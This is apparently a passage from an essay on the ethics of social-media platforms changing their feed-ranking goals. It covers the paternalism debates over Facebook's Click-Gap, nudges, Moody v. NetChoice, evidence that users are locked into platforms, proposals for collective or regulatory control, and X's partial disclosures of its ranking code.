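Castro and colleagues hold that even if Click-Gap is paternalistic, nobody could reasonably reject it. They think it implausible that seeing less fake news harms users, and they find no loss of liberty or autonomy, as they argued when rejecting Dworkin's definition. A user might object that Facebook took away posts without her consent. They answer that the Consent principle forbids using people, not merely affecting them, and that using someone means intending that her presence or participation help achieve one's end. Click-Gap doesn't need anything from the user who would have liked more fake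 news.

Publishers of fake news have a more obvious complaint, because they lose readers. But they can still post, and Rubel, Castro and Pham (2021), in *Epistemic Paternalism and Social Media*, argue that an interest in spreading misinformation is not weighty. Facebook isn't using the publishers either, as it would be if it publicly shamed a few of them to deter the rest.

The philosophers weigh this against the harm to people who fall ill because misinformation has made others hesitant about vaccines. As evidence that such measures work, they cite a study in which the sharing of fake news on Facebook fell by about 75 per cent after the company banned it from advertisements in 2016. Because that measure was a ban on a type of advertising, the study offers little evidence of how well gently demoting ordinary posts would work.

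### Why they want such policies to last

The argument so far shows only that Facebook may use Click-Gap. Castro and colleagues also say that Facebook must adopt such policies, because people who are misled or fall ill have a very strong claim against a company that does nothing. Because so much of the information circulating online is bad, they want many epistemically paternalistic policies to be a "perennial" part of the internet.

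Their 2021 chapter adds stronger measures against echo chambers, which are groups that exclude and discredit outside sources. Reddit, for example, could put a link to opposing views in a group's menu, or stop moderators from banning people for being women. They accept that the second measure limits the moderators' freedom, but the moderators were using that freedom to shut other people out.

Meta may have stopped using Click-Gap. In July 2025, it recorded in the change log of its *Content Distribution Guidelines* that it had removed the Click-Gap guideline and thirteen others. When it removed guidelines in earlier years, it usually explained that it no longer demoted the content or handled it in another way. It gave no reason for removing Click-Gap, so the log doesn't establish whether the demotion has stopped. If Meta has ended the demotion without replacing it, the philosophers' own test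 counts against that decision, because people harmed by misinformation could object to it for the same reasons they could object to inaction in 2019. Such a policy is hard to make permanent, because a company that may introduce it on its own authority can usually end it the same way.

### Nudges

A separate defence of changing feeds for users' good comes from libertarian paternalism, which the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein made famous. Sunstein (2026), in *Paternalism after behavioral economics*, distinguishes it from coercive paternalism, which favours mandates and bans, and from antipaternalism. Libertarian paternalists favour nudges, which change the setting of a choice to make one option more likely while still letting people easily choose another.

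Proponents of nudging mostly aim to steer people towards what they already value. *Nudging and Social Media* (Campbell, 2022) cites an Iowa study in which 97 per cent of participants supported organ donation, but fewer than half of those supporters had signed their driving licences to say they would donate. A law that presumes consent but lets anyone opt out would bring donation closer to what most of them say they want.

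Campbell also argues that many nudges are unavoidable. The cafeteria manager in Dworkin's example has to put the food somewhere, and any arrangement makes some dishes easier to reach. Facebook likewise has to give its notifications some colour and position. The same argument applies to ranking, because posts have to come in some order, and even a newest-first feed favours people who post often. Facebook can't avoid influencing what people read, so doing so can't be wrong in itself.

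Campbell thinks a nudge is acceptable only if its designer is willing to defend it openly to the people it influences (the publicity condition) and those people can easily resist it. He thinks most nudges on social media meet both conditions, since anyone can ignore a notification or turn off YouTube's autoplay. But he objects to their effects. Platforms nudge people to spend more time on them, which he considers bad for people, and have promoted eating-disorder content to girls. He would like platforms to use the same techniques to benefit people. For example, YouTube could interrupt a viewer after five or six videos with a message about how long she has been watching, which she couldn't dismiss for ten or fifteen seconds.

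Changes to a ranking objective fit this defence less well than his own examples do. A user can turn off autoplay or quickly scroll past a post she doesn't want, but she can't turn off a new weight on comments or get back the posts that the old weights would have put at the top. If she doesn't know that anything has changed, she has no reason to resist. An undisclosed change of goal will therefore usually break the second limit, even if the company means to help her. It need not break the first, because a company can be willing to defend a change that nobody has asked it about.

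A platform that nudges people towards the good also has to know what is good for them. Campbell treats it as an empirical fact that spending more time on social media is harmful, but one review he cites, covering sixteen studies, found that using it can be both positive and negative.

### Correcting means and replacing ends

Both defences are appealing largely because the company seems only to be helping people get what they want, which would make its paternalism weak in Dworkin's sense. Click-Gap does seem to correct the means to a goal people already have. People mostly read news to find out what is happening, and a site that exploits Facebook's ranking gets in the way of that.

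Castro and colleagues consider a user for whom this isn't true. He wants to oppose vaccines no matter what, perhaps because he values belonging to a community of conspiracy theorists more than being right. If Facebook changed his mind, it would be replacing his goal with its own. They reply that Click-Gap is far too mild to do that. They are probably right, but this defence wouldn't cover a version strong enough to convert committed opponents of vaccination. Castro and colleagues concede that the mildness that makes such policies justifiable may also limit what they achieve.

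The distinction also depends on how one describes a person's ends. If a company says that its users' end is to live well, it can present almost any change as a better means. A company that halves the number of political posts might say that people come to the site to enjoy themselves and that politics makes it less enjoyable. A user who came to follow an election would not recognise that as her purpose. The company is correcting her means only if it serves an end that she would recognise as her own and that is specific enough for her to tell if the company had failed to serve it.

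### If Facebook had kept Click-Gap secret

Facebook briefed about two dozen journalists on Click-Gap at its headquarters and issued a press release, according to *Facebook's battle against disinformation adds a new weapon* (Ingram and Collins, 2019). Castro and colleagues give two reasons why the measure respects Consent. They write that Facebook had been open about its campaign against fake news, and that "in any event" people should expect whoever curates a news feed to use discretion, especially against misleading content. Neither the second reason nor their distinction between using people and affecting them depends on Facebook's openness, so their reasoning implies that a secret Click-Gap would also have been permissible.

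The same reasoning gives much less support to some other secret changes. When Facebook gave points to comments in 2018, it moved a post up a user's feed partly so that she would comment and her comment would keep someone else posting. Facebook intended her participation to contribute to its own end, which is what the philosophers mean by using someone. She had no real opportunity to agree, because Facebook had not published the points or the reason for them. Secrecy weakens the philosophers' case most when a new objective works through what users do, as objectives built on engagement generally do, and least when the company is just keeping something out of users' way.

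People may also object to secrecy even when they accept the goal. *Covington Interim Report* (Kyl, 2019), a study done for Facebook of conservatives' complaints about the company, drew on interviews with about 133 conservative organisations, individuals and lawmakers. The report does not mention Click-Gap, but those interviewed generally supported Facebook's aim of demoting clickbait and spam while finding its policies for doing so too opaque. They were not a sample of ordinary users, and many had an interest in protecting their own reach. Even so, it is reasonable to accept a goal and refuse to let a company pursue it by means that nobody can check, because the company may be mistaken about which posts are clickbait.

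Competition doesn't remove this complaint. Sunstein, in *Behavioral economics and paternalism*, mentions a familiar view that the free market makes paternalism by private companies less troubling than paternalism by governments. A customer who dislikes how a company treats her can go elsewhere, but she won't leave over a change she hasn't noticed.

### Goals on which users disagree

The case for Click-Gap depends on nearly everyone wanting accurate beliefs, but people differ in how much politics they want to see.

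Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin found in *Facebook Killed News Feed Fixes Over Fear of Conservative Backlash* that Facebook reduced political content in the months before the 2020 US election without announcing all of the changes. It disclosed the general reduction only a week before the vote, apparently because Zuckerberg had to answer questions under oath. According to an internal report from January 2020, many users associated the site with exhaustion, stress and anger, and some blamed it for lost friendships. Cameron and colleagues think Facebook was worried that these users would leave. Its motives therefore appear to have been mixed, but users still benefit from relief from constant quarrelling.

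Under the test of reasonable rejection, a user who relies on Facebook to follow an election has a better complaint about this change than a user who misses fake news has about losing it, because she loses accurate information that she wants. The philosophers can't tell her that the change protects her from beliefs she would disown. People who post about politics also have a better complaint than fake-news publishers. A local candidate or a campaign group isn't spreading misinformation, so the reason for discounting those publishers' interests doesn't apply to them.

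Facebook could have helped users exhausted by politics by offering a setting for political content, as Instagram did in 2024. Without that alternative, the need to help them might have outweighed these complaints. Castro and colleagues count the availability of volunteers against the contagion experiment, and by the same reasoning the availability of a setting counts against reducing politics for everyone. Some users would dislike whichever default Facebook chose, but they would have much less to complain about if they knew of the setting and could change it in a few seconds. Castro and colleagues' argument therefore supports silently demoting scams and hoaxes better than it supports silently deciding how political, serious or cheerful everyone's feed should be.

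### Should a company care less about its users?

Donohue agrees that Facebook did nothing wrong by adopting Click-Gap, but she thinks the question of whether it was paternalistic is misleading. She imagines a company, MetaE, that cares about profit but also wants to act rightly. When its engineers propose Click-Gap, its ethics committee notices that this would be paternalistic, because the company would be trying to improve what users know without regard to their preferences. To avoid the charge, the committee could advise MetaE to stop caring whether its users are well informed, to look for measures with a different aim, or always to let users refuse. The easiest of these is to stop caring. Donohue finds this advice absurd because she thinks companies should care more about their users.

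She adds that the charge probably doesn't apply to the real company anyway, because Ryan's definition requires a single motive and the company is unlikely to have had only one. Under that definition, a company could apparently avoid the charge by having a selfish motive as well as a kind one.

The best reply to the MetaE example is that the ethics committee has overlooked a better way to avoid paternalism, which is for MetaE to stop disregarding its users' wishes. MetaE can go on caring about its users, ask them what they want before it acts, and let the answers affect what it does. It need not give each user a veto, because a company that would drop a measure after learning that its users opposed it is not acting regardless of their wishes.

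Mixed motives call for a change to the definition. Dworkin's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the case of a legislature that passes a law for paternalistic reasons when there are other reasons sufficient to justify it. One could stop requiring a single motive and call a change paternalistic to the extent that the company justifies it by users' good without regard to what they want. A change could then count as paternalistic even if the company also made it for profit. Outsiders could also apply this definition more easily, because they can read a company's justification but can only guess at its motives. It does little for undisclosed changes, though, because the company gives no justification for them.

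Castro and colleagues also have the defence that they never told companies to avoid paternalism. They conclude that people should judge measures like Click-Gap by how they affect well-being, autonomy and freedom, rather than by whether they are paternalistic. Donohue asks why, in that case, anyone should work out whether the label applies. One answer is that the label can be useful without being decisive, because someone who learns that she has acted paternalistically learns that she did not take the other person's wishes into account, and she can then consider whether she should have.

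The comparison with teachers doesn't resolve Donohue's doubt about whether a company is in any position to be paternalistic. She thinks that paternalism, if it is ever justified, requires the right relationship, such as a parent's with a child, and that a for-profit business doesn't have that relationship with its customers. A teacher's job is to improve what pupils know, and schools answer to parents and the public for how teachers do it. Facebook's users joined to see their friends' posts, and nobody appointed the company to educate them. Castro and colleagues left special relationships, among other considerations, out of their test. If Donohue is right that such relationships matter, a user could object even to a change that improved her feed, because the decision was not the company's to make alone.

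## The dispute over whose decision the goal is: the company's, the users' or the public's

A company can answer Donohue that the decision is entirely its own. Facebook built its feed, pays to run it and doesn't force anyone to use it. On this view, a user who dislikes the new weight on comments is like a newspaper reader who dislikes the new front page. Both can complain or leave, but neither has a right to make the decision.

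### The company's claim

The argument from ownership usually comes with an argument from choice, which Donohue describes and then rejects. According to this argument, a company may change its algorithm or its goals because users who object can switch to something else, and the company learns from their leaving that it has made a mistake. Users also accepted the terms of service when they joined. The philosopher Seth Lazar wants much more public control over platforms, but in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute he grants that a platform can expect people who join to know its rules, and that their agreement gives it some authority over them if the rules are reasonable.

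There is also a practical argument, which is that nobody can work out the right weight for a comment just by thinking about it. Facebook set its points partly by experiment, and a company that needed users' agreement before every trial would run fewer trials and take longer to correct its mistakes. Even Lazar thinks that platforms' ability to experiment and get immediate feedback could be invaluable for serving people better.

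This is a good argument for letting companies test and adjust, but it doesn't show that they should choose what counts as success. Facebook could not establish through trials, however many it ran, that getting people to write more posts was a good goal.

### Ranking as editorial judgement

American companies can also make a constitutional argument. In 2021 Florida and Texas passed laws restricting how large platforms could remove, demote or label posts, and trade associations whose members include Facebook and YouTube sued. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), Justice Elena Kagan compared the companies to newspaper editors, cable operators and parade organisers, who all make something of their own from other people's messages. The Court had ruled in 1974 that Florida could not force a newspaper to print a political candidate's reply to its criticism. Kagan reasoned that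 a platform applying its content rules to choose or order the posts in a feed also makes "expressive choices", and that Texas could not override them to get a mix of views it preferred. The legal scholar Eugene Volokh, on his blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), agrees with the Court that platforms have the same broad power over their curated feeds as newspapers have over their pages.

The ruling settled less than this suggests, since the justices struck down neither law. They sent both cases back because the lower courts had not weighed each law's unconstitutional uses against its legitimate ones. Only five of the nine justices joined the passage about feeds, and Justice Clarence Thomas objected that the Court did not need to discuss particular feeds.

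In a footnote to her opinion, Kagan also set aside feeds that respond "solely to how users act online". Justice Amy Coney Barrett, one of the five, wondered whether the Constitution protects an algorithm that just shows each user whatever it predicts she will like. She raised the same doubt about a company that tells an AI tool to remove "hateful" posts and leaves the judgement to the tool, and about a platform whose foreign executives decide what it will carry. The privacy group EPIC, in *In NetChoice Cases, Supreme Court Labels a Surprisingly Narrow Class of Online Platform Company Activities as Protected Expression*, reads the decision much more narrowly than Volokh does. EPIC had filed a brief urging the Court to be cautious, so it has an interest in that reading, but Barrett's doubts leave room for it.

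The distinction in the footnote matters for changes to a ranking objective. Click-Gap and Facebook's publisher score reflected a view about which sources deserve attention, which is close to what the majority protected. A weight on comments mostly passes on what users do, though somebody still had to decide that comments should count for more than likes. The editorial argument is therefore strongest for the changes that philosophers call paternalistic and weakest for those meant to increase engagement. It is also hard to reconcile with the familiar defence that a feed only gives people what they want, because a feed expresses less of the company's view the more closely it follows its users.

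The First Amendment limits what governments may do to a platform but doesn't define the platform's duties to its users. An editor who promises local news and quietly fills the paper with whatever sells breaks no rule of press freedom but still lets readers down. Those readers can at least compare today's front page with yesterday's, while a feed's users can't easily make a similar comparison.

Lazar rejects the appeal to self-expression altogether. In his view, platforms govern because they make and enforce the norms for how people communicate, and they affect who has power over whom by distributing attention. He argues that those who govern others cannot treat the principles they govern by as merely a form of self-expression.

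### Can users leave?

These objections would matter less if users could easily leave. To measure how hard leaving is, the economists Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, ran experiments with more than 1,000 American college students in the summer of 2023. Their main results cover 371 TikTok users and 235 Instagram users.

The researchers first asked each student how much money she would want for deactivating her account for four weeks while everyone else stayed on the platform. They then asked how much she would want if the other participating students at her university were also being offered money to deactivate. Finally, they asked her to value an arrangement in which all participating students, including her, would be off the platform for those four weeks. She could either ask to be paid for this or offer to pay for it.

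The students had a reason to answer honestly. The economists told them that a computer would generate an offer for a randomly selected student, who would receive it only if she had said she would accept less. A student who overstated her price risked losing a deal she would have liked, and one who understated it risked having to accept a bad one.

| | TikTok users | Instagram users |
|---|---|---|
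| Average payment wanted for leaving alone | $55 | $47 |
| Average payment wanted if other students are also asked to leave | $39 | $37 |
| Average amount they would pay for everyone to leave | $24 | $6 |
| Share who would be better off if everyone left | 60% | 46% |

The fall from $55 to $39 is a network effect, because TikTok is worth less to a student when fewer of her peers use it. The change of sign in the third row is more surprising, since it means the average user wanted to be paid to leave by herself but would have paid for everybody to leave together. In the economists' framework, the difference between these two amounts measures how much worse it is to be off a platform that others use than for everybody to be off it. For TikTok that is 55 + 24 = $79 over four weeks, and for Instagram it is 47 + 6 = $53.

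Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues call this a product market trap. In *Product market traps in social media* (2026), they asked users who wished a platform did not exist why they still used it. The most common answer was fear of missing out, given by 76 per cent for Instagram and 40 per cent for TikTok. Only 5 per cent of the students would have preferred a world without map apps such as Google Maps, so they were not simply hostile to technology.

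The true share of trapped users in this sample is uncertain and could plausibly be anywhere from a third to three-fifths. Only 57 per cent of the TikTok users and 46 per cent of the Instagram users agreed to take part in a deactivation study, and those who refused probably valued the platforms more. Among Instagram users, 57 per cent of those who agreed and 39 per cent of those who refused said they would prefer a world without Instagram. Weighting the two groups by size gives about 47 per cent. For TikTok, users' choices involving money imply that 60 per cent would gain if the platform did not exist, but only 33 per cent said they would prefer a world without it.

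The collective option was also partly hypothetical, because it depended on recruiting two-thirds of the students at a university. The Instagram group put the chance of that at about 45 per cent on average. Those who thought it more likely valued the platform's existence even less, so doubts about recruitment probably didn't cause the result. College students may fear missing out more than older adults do. Some of the economists have also founded a company, Nomo, that organises collective breaks from social media, which gives them a stake in the idea. Still, *Notes on Randomized Controlled Trials for Studying Social Media Harms* (2026), a paper on research methods, calls the evidence that such traps exist compelling.

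The students were valuing whole platforms, not changes in ranking. But the results undermine the inference that a user who stays accepts what the company did. They also suggest how much worse a company can make a feed before users leave. A user who would need $55 to give up TikTok for four weeks will stay after a change that makes those weeks worth $20 less to her. If two more such changes follow, she will leave after the third, and the company may conclude that only the third was a mistake.

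Users sometimes leave a site over changes to it. *Reddit Rehab* (2025), a study of how Reddit's users responded when it shut out popular apps, reviews earlier cases. Many people abandoned the question-and-answer site Answerbag after a redesign removed features they liked. Each departure makes a site less attractive to those who remain, which can lead more of them to leave. But people who moved from Twitter to Mastodon often used both for a while and then went back. Unlike a new number in a settings file, the Answerbag redesign was also visible to everyone at once, which gave users a shared reason to go.

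A platform can still affect people who leave it. *Notes on Randomized Controlled Trials* gives the example of Alice, who quits social media while her best friends keep using it heavily and get into the habit of comparing themselves with others. She still lives among people whom the platform has changed. For Lazar, this is one reason why users' consent can't give a company enough authority, because users can't consent for everyone else the feed affects.

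### Donohue's three grounds for sharing the decision

Donohue's view that paternalism is objectionable when it takes over another person's decision draws largely on the philosopher Seana Shiffrin. In one of her examples, a mother may insist that her son wear a coat to school when it is 16°F (about −9°C) outside. But if he has two equally warm coats and she insists on the blue one, she has gone too far, whether she thinks blue is good for him or just likes blue. She ignores his wishes in both cases, so the difference must be whose decision it is.

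If the ranking of a feed is partly the users' decision, a company that makes it alone oversteps, whether it seeks profit, users' happiness or both. This objection doesn't depend on knowing the managers' motives, which may be mixed.

Donohue also disagrees with Castro and colleagues about what respect for autonomy requires. She reads them as treating autonomy as something a company can increase, for example by making sure that people's beliefs rest on accurate information. She thinks of it as a boundary that others shouldn't cross. Someone who let a person hear only true things might make that person more autonomous in Castro and colleagues' sense, but could still be interfering in a decision that was the person's to make.

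Owning the feed gives Facebook control of it, but in her view ownership does not give the company the whole right to that control. She tentatively offers three grounds for dividing the right among the company, its users and society.

Donohue's first argument is based on Facebook's size. About seven in ten American adults used the platform in 2021, and she argues that society has a claim to take part in decisions with such a large effect on what people think and value. This supports the public's claim better than any individual user's. But a dominant newspaper also affects what people think, and the U.S. Supreme Court has repeatedly refused to let governments rebalance what private publishers say, however much influence they have. A defender of Donohue could answer that society can have a moral claim to be heard even if the state has no right to dictate the contents.

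Her next argument is that some people can reach their relatives or customers only through Facebook, and that the company profits from this dependence, which it created. The students' answers are good evidence of dependence, since many kept using a platform they would have paid to be rid of. Dependence is a matter of degree, though, and a company whose service people could easily drop would owe them less of a say.

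Her last argument is that users signed up for one thing and helped make it a success, which gives them a claim to a say when the company changes it. Facebook's users write the posts that fill the feed, and the records of what they do train the models that rank it. They contribute more than a shop's customers, who also make it a success by buying from it, but who nobody thinks should vote on how it arranges the shelves.

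### Why no right to opt out?

Donohue is sceptical of a strict right to refuse updates, which would let users keep the old weights when the company brings in new ones. Such a right might seem to follow if the feed is partly the user's, but she argues that no past ranking has any special moral standing, so there is no reason to entitle people to the previous version. The company chose the old weights without asking anyone either. And if a change is meant to slow the spread of misinformation, letting people opt out could defeat it, because those who do will go on passing false stories to everyone else.

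The point about past rankings is hard to reconcile with her argument that users' contributions give them a say specifically because the company keeps changing what they joined. She says elsewhere that the arrangement should be up to everyone "all the way down", not only when a company alters it. The contributions argument would be more consistent if it rested on what users supply every day instead of what the company once offered them.

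She concludes that Facebook's users have no complaint against Click-Gap but do have a general complaint that they lack both individual control over their feeds and a collective say in the algorithm. Facebook made the Click-Gap decision without them, but she probably thinks the wrong lies in the arrangement that excludes users, not in every decision made under it. Similarly, people under an unelected government can object to having no vote without objecting to its law against drunk driving. She also thinks Click-Gap's public purpose helps justify it, though she doubts whether Meta is the right body to decide which public purposes are worth pursuing.

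The same reasoning gives less support to other changes. A company that changes the weight given to comments to win more visits cannot cite such a purpose, so its users could object to the decision itself as well as to their exclusion from it.

### Individual settings

Donohue suggests that Meta may owe people more choice over how it arranges their feeds, but she doesn't say exactly how companies and users should share the decision. Settings suit decisions that mostly affect the person making them, such as whether to favour friends or news in their own feed. A later section discusses the case for letting users set the goal themselves.

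Settings help less when the effects of a decision depend on what other people choose. In the TikTok results, 92 per cent of users placed a positive value on keeping their accounts while others kept theirs, yet 60 per cent would have been better off if everyone had left. A setting lets each user choose only for herself. Ranking may work in a similar way. A user who turns down quarrels in her feed will see fewer of them, but her friends will still write for an audience whose feeds reward quarrelling.

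Lazar makes this a general objection to relying on consumer choice. He argues that many problems in public communication come from choices that are good for each person but collectively harmful. He is therefore doubtful about middleware, third-party software that would rank a platform's posts for the user, but he sees more promise in language-model assistants that could ask people what they want.

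### Votes and assemblies

*Improving social media for democratic discourse* (Cheng, Farzmahdi and colleagues, 2026) makes two proposals that would let people set priorities together. In one, communal feed curation, a group such as hobbyists or people with a common outlook designs a feed around its shared values and publishes it with a mission statement. Anyone may subscribe, but nobody has to. This is close to individual choice, except that the group shares the work of designing the feed.

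In the more ambitious daily algorithm ballot, users answer one question each morning about what the feed should favour that day. A user might choose local news over viral posts. By midday a banner shows the result for her region, for example 30 per cent more local news, 15 per cent more views from across the political divide and 20 per cent fewer viral posts. Everyone's feed there then follows that result for 24 hours, while still taking each person's follows and interests into account.

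Both are sketches by a group made up mostly of neuroscientists at Columbia University, who present no trial of either. Cheng and colleagues expect low turnout, attempts to rig the vote and a fall in engagement. Low turnout could be a serious problem, because if 5 per cent of users vote on a yes-or-no question, just over 2.5 per cent can decide it for everybody. Cheng and colleagues suggest putting the ballot in the header of the feed and limiting it to verified accounts, which would help with turnout and fraud but wouldn't make the voters representative.

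Voters would also find it hard to know what they were voting for, because the effect of a change depends on the existing weights, which they may never have seen. Suppose a ballot raises the weight on comments by 30 per cent. In the example of posts A and B, B overtakes A when that weight passes 4. If the old weight was 3, the new one is 3.9 and A still ranks first. If the old weight was 3.5, the new one is 4.55 and B overtakes A.

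An assembly would deal with some of this. A few hundred users, chosen at random and given time to question engineers, could learn what a weight does, and other users would not need to vote every day. That would partly answer Lazar, who suspects that most people don't want to be so involved in governing themselves. But it would not answer his worry about "participation theater", in which a company advertises its democratic intentions while keeping control of the agenda and of what happens afterwards. His example is Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews some of the company's content decisions. He thinks it has made some good judgements, but Meta sets its remit and decides how to carry out its rulings. A ballot on local news and viral posts would also be participation theater if the company never let users vote on advertising or viewing time.

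Collective decisions also leave some people worse off. Judging by the students' answers, a vote to shut TikTok on campus could pass against the interests of the roughly 40 per cent of users who did not stand to gain. A vote on ranking would do less harm, but a user whose neighbours vote for less politics in election week has much the same complaint as a user whose platform reduces it without asking. She will, however, have had a vote, and the banner will tell her the result.

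### Regulation

Elected governments have a kind of authority that no company ballot can match. To show why authority matters, Lazar imagines an AI that runs all public communication, serves everyone's interests and treats everyone fairly. One could still ask what gives it the right to rule. People reasonably disagree about what communication is for, so somebody has to decide, and Lazar regards democratic authorisation as the gold standard.

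He does not want ministers choosing weights, however. States are the most powerful bodies that public debate has to hold to account, and authoritarian governments could use tools built for democratic ones. Platforms also cross borders, so one country's voters could decide for people who never elected their government. He wants elected governments to set a broad mandate and stay out of daily decisions. Independent public platforms, modelled on the BBC, could carry out that mandate. So could private companies, if fines and a different business model stopped them from depending on engagement.

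Bursztyn and colleagues would regulate whatever makes people worse off for staying away. They note that TikTok hides comments from people without accounts and X hides full threads, and they suggest that regulators could change the default number and type of notifications. They estimate that even a tax high enough to drive every student in their sample off the platforms would leave those students better off on average, though they consider a complete shutdown unrealistic and probably undesirable. They are not convinced that splitting up large platforms would free people from the trap.

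In the United States, a law dictating what feeds should favour would soon face a challenge under *Moody*. The Supreme Court left room for regulation on many subjects, including competition, but not for a state to regulate simply because it wants a different balance of opinion. A law specifying who must take part in setting a ranking objective might fare better in court than one that sets the objective itself, though the Court has not decided that question.

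Lazar accepts that, until better institutions exist, a company can have provisional authority because it is competent and nobody else is available, as long as it aims at the public good and helps to bring about proper regulation. Facebook's decision to give its publisher score more weight after the 2020 election is about the best candidate on record for such authority. Votes were still being disputed, and no legislature or assembly could have acted within days. But the emergency did not require Facebook to keep the score secret, and the secrecy prevented anyone outside the company from reviewing the decision.

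## The view that changes must be disclosed

When Facebook gave its publisher score more weight after the 2020 election, it could have told everyone the same day. Someone who objects to secret changes may want only this disclosure. She can accept that the company owns the feed, means well and should even make the decision alone, as long as the people whose feeds it changes can find out.

### The publicity condition

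John Rawls argued in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that everyone must be able to know the principles of justice. This counts against any principle that works only while people are unaware of it. In *Nudge* (2008), Thaler and Sunstein turned the idea into the publicity condition, which rules out any nudge that its designer would not openly defend. Campbell adds that the condition expresses respect, because it discourages designers of choices from using people as tools.

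Read literally, the condition requires only willingness, so a company can meet it without telling anyone. Campbell can accept this because his examples, such as Facebook changing its notifications from blue to red, were visible to every user. He writes that platforms have built such things "right in front of our eyes, not in secrecy". But users can't directly see a change to a ranking weight.

Thaler and Sunstein discuss a case much closer to ranking, in which a government announces that it will use subliminal advertising to discourage heavy drinking. They would still object even if the government defended the policy openly, because people can't see the individual messages and so can't monitor them. A line in the terms of service saying that the company adjusts its ranking from time to time has the same defect. To help users, the condition has to require actual notice of the particular change.

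### Hidden influence

In *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) define online manipulation as using information technology to covertly influence someone's decisions by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how that person decides. Such manipulation can cost people money, but they think the deeper harm is to autonomy. Their longer paper, *Online Manipulation* (2019), discusses advertising aimed at vulnerable teenagers, software that nudges workers, and psychological profiling of voters.

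Giving comments more weight in the ranking without telling users is covert. If the change works because people find it hard to leave an insult unanswered, it also exploits a weakness. But a secret change that made feeds calmer might exploit no weakness, in which case it would not be manipulation on this definition. An argument that a beneficial secret change is wrong has to rest on what secrecy stops people from doing.

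Suppose the managers are right that most people enjoy a more talkative feed, but the user who now sees post B first is an exception. She can't object or adapt to a change she doesn't know about. If she knew that comments counted for more, she might stop answering strangers who annoy her and comment on her cousin's news instead. Without knowing this, she gets more of the same each time she replies in irritation. People who pressed Facebook's angry face on posts they disliked were in this position for years. She might also want to leave, which is much easier if her friends learn of the change when she does.

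Managers who keep a change secret also make it harder to find out that it was a mistake. If they are wrong about what makes people happy, they will see more comments and few complaints, and conclude that the change has worked. Users who know the date of a change can tell the company that their feeds got worse after it. A company that cares about its users has more reason to tell them, because it has more to lose from being wrong about them.

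This argument supports the claim that secrecy is risky better than the claim that it is always wrong. A company can discover some mistakes through surveys, and users lose very little when it hides a tiny change that they would have welcomed. Hiding such a change still seems disrespectful, as it would be for a doctor to give a patient the right drug without telling her. But the disrespect is slight when the change is slight, so the duty to tell people has to depend on how much the company changes.

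### Four things a company could disclose

"Be transparent" can mean publishing the goal, the weights, the code, or measurements of what a change did to users, and each is useful to different people.

| What the company publishes | What a user can do with it | What an outside researcher can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| The goal | Decide whether she shares it, and complain if the feed doesn't serve it | Test the feed against it, if the company also says how it measures success |
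| The weights | See which of her actions count, and act differently | Recalculate scores for given predictions, and measure changes between versions |
| The code | Very little directly | Trace the filters and look for special treatment, but reproduce real feeds only with the trained model and data |
| Measured effects | Judge whether the change is likely to be good for her | Check the company's conclusions, and compare one change with another |

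A goal on its own can mean very little, as users found when Facebook promised them "meaningful" interactions. Mozilla's *Building a more responsible recommending ecosystem* asks companies to publish what their systems optimise for and the metrics they use. It notes that even "engagement" is too simple a description, because a company can measure it in countless ways. Mozilla also wants companies to put this information on one page with a change log.

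Weights are more precise but easy to misread. In August 2026 X published a weight of −234 for reporting a post and 0.5 for liking it, and some readers concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. The next day, as Antipov describes, X's developers added a reminder that the weights apply to probabilities, and that a report is on average more than a thousand times less likely than a like. If a viewer has a 2 per cent chance of liking a post and a 0.002 per cent chance of reporting it, the possible like adds 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.01 to the score and the possible report subtracts 0.00002 × 234 = 0.0047, less than half as much.

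Of the four, only measured effects are direct evidence of whether a change was good for anyone. A user could know every weight used to rank her feed and still not know whether people who use it sleep worse.

### X's releases as a test

X is the only major social network to have published parts of its ranking code, according to Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026). It has done so several times, so its record shows how much each kind of disclosure achieves.

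Elon Musk set a useful standard for Twitter's 2023 code release. In a post that *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026) quotes, he wrote that any interested person would be able to work out "with reasonable accuracy" what users would probably see. The release fell well short of that. NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics found that it lacked key parameters, the trained model and the data. Twitter did publish a separate table of weights, but Narayanan warned in his Knight First Amendment Institute commentary that the table would stay useful only if the company kept it up to date.

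His warning was justified. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026), a study of ranking on X, gives the weight on replies as 13.5 under the older system and 5.0 in the list that X published in August 2026. The two lists don't show when X cut the weight, or whether it did so all at once. The earlier weight is also unclear, because Allen read the 2023 weights as making a reply worth 54 likes, which implies a weight of 27 if a like counted 0.5. Until X published the new list, anyone who relied on the old one could have been wrong about how much replies mattered by a factor of two or more.

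PPC Land reported that on 10 January 2026 Musk promised a new release of X's feed code within a week, and further releases every four weeks with notes to "help you understand what changed". The January code included less about the weights than the 2023 release. Engadget reported that X withheld the weights "for security reasons". heise online's *X Releases Timeline Algorithm* pointed out that readers could learn that a block counted against a post and a reply for it, but not by how much.

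John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, told Engadget that the code was "redacted" and gave only a pretence of transparency because nobody could use it for a proper audit. Ruggero Lazzaroni, who simulates social media platforms at the University of Graz, had the code to run the algorithm but not the model it needs. The May release still lacked the weights, according to *X just open sourced its algorithm*.

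In July Musk went further and promised to publish all of X's code once staff had checked it for security flaws. He also said he would invite outside reviewers to confirm that the live system matched the published code, according to TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026) ("Musk: X goes fully open source, post recommendation algorithm completely public"). The outside review is the more important promise, because published code alone doesn't prove what X runs. Hutchinson's *Elon Musk says he will open-source X codebase* (2026) noted that Musk's earlier offers of transparency had fallen short.

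The release of 13 August was much fuller. X published its working weights, its filters and the code that trains and runs Phoenix, the model that predicts users' responses, but not everything needed to reproduce a real person's feed. Antipov reports that X supplied synthetic data and smaller configurations for outsiders to experiment with. An anonymous guide to the code, *What's missing*, lists Phoenix's trained parameters and the advertising auction among the omissions, and says that X had replaced several cut-offs with the placeholder 9.99.

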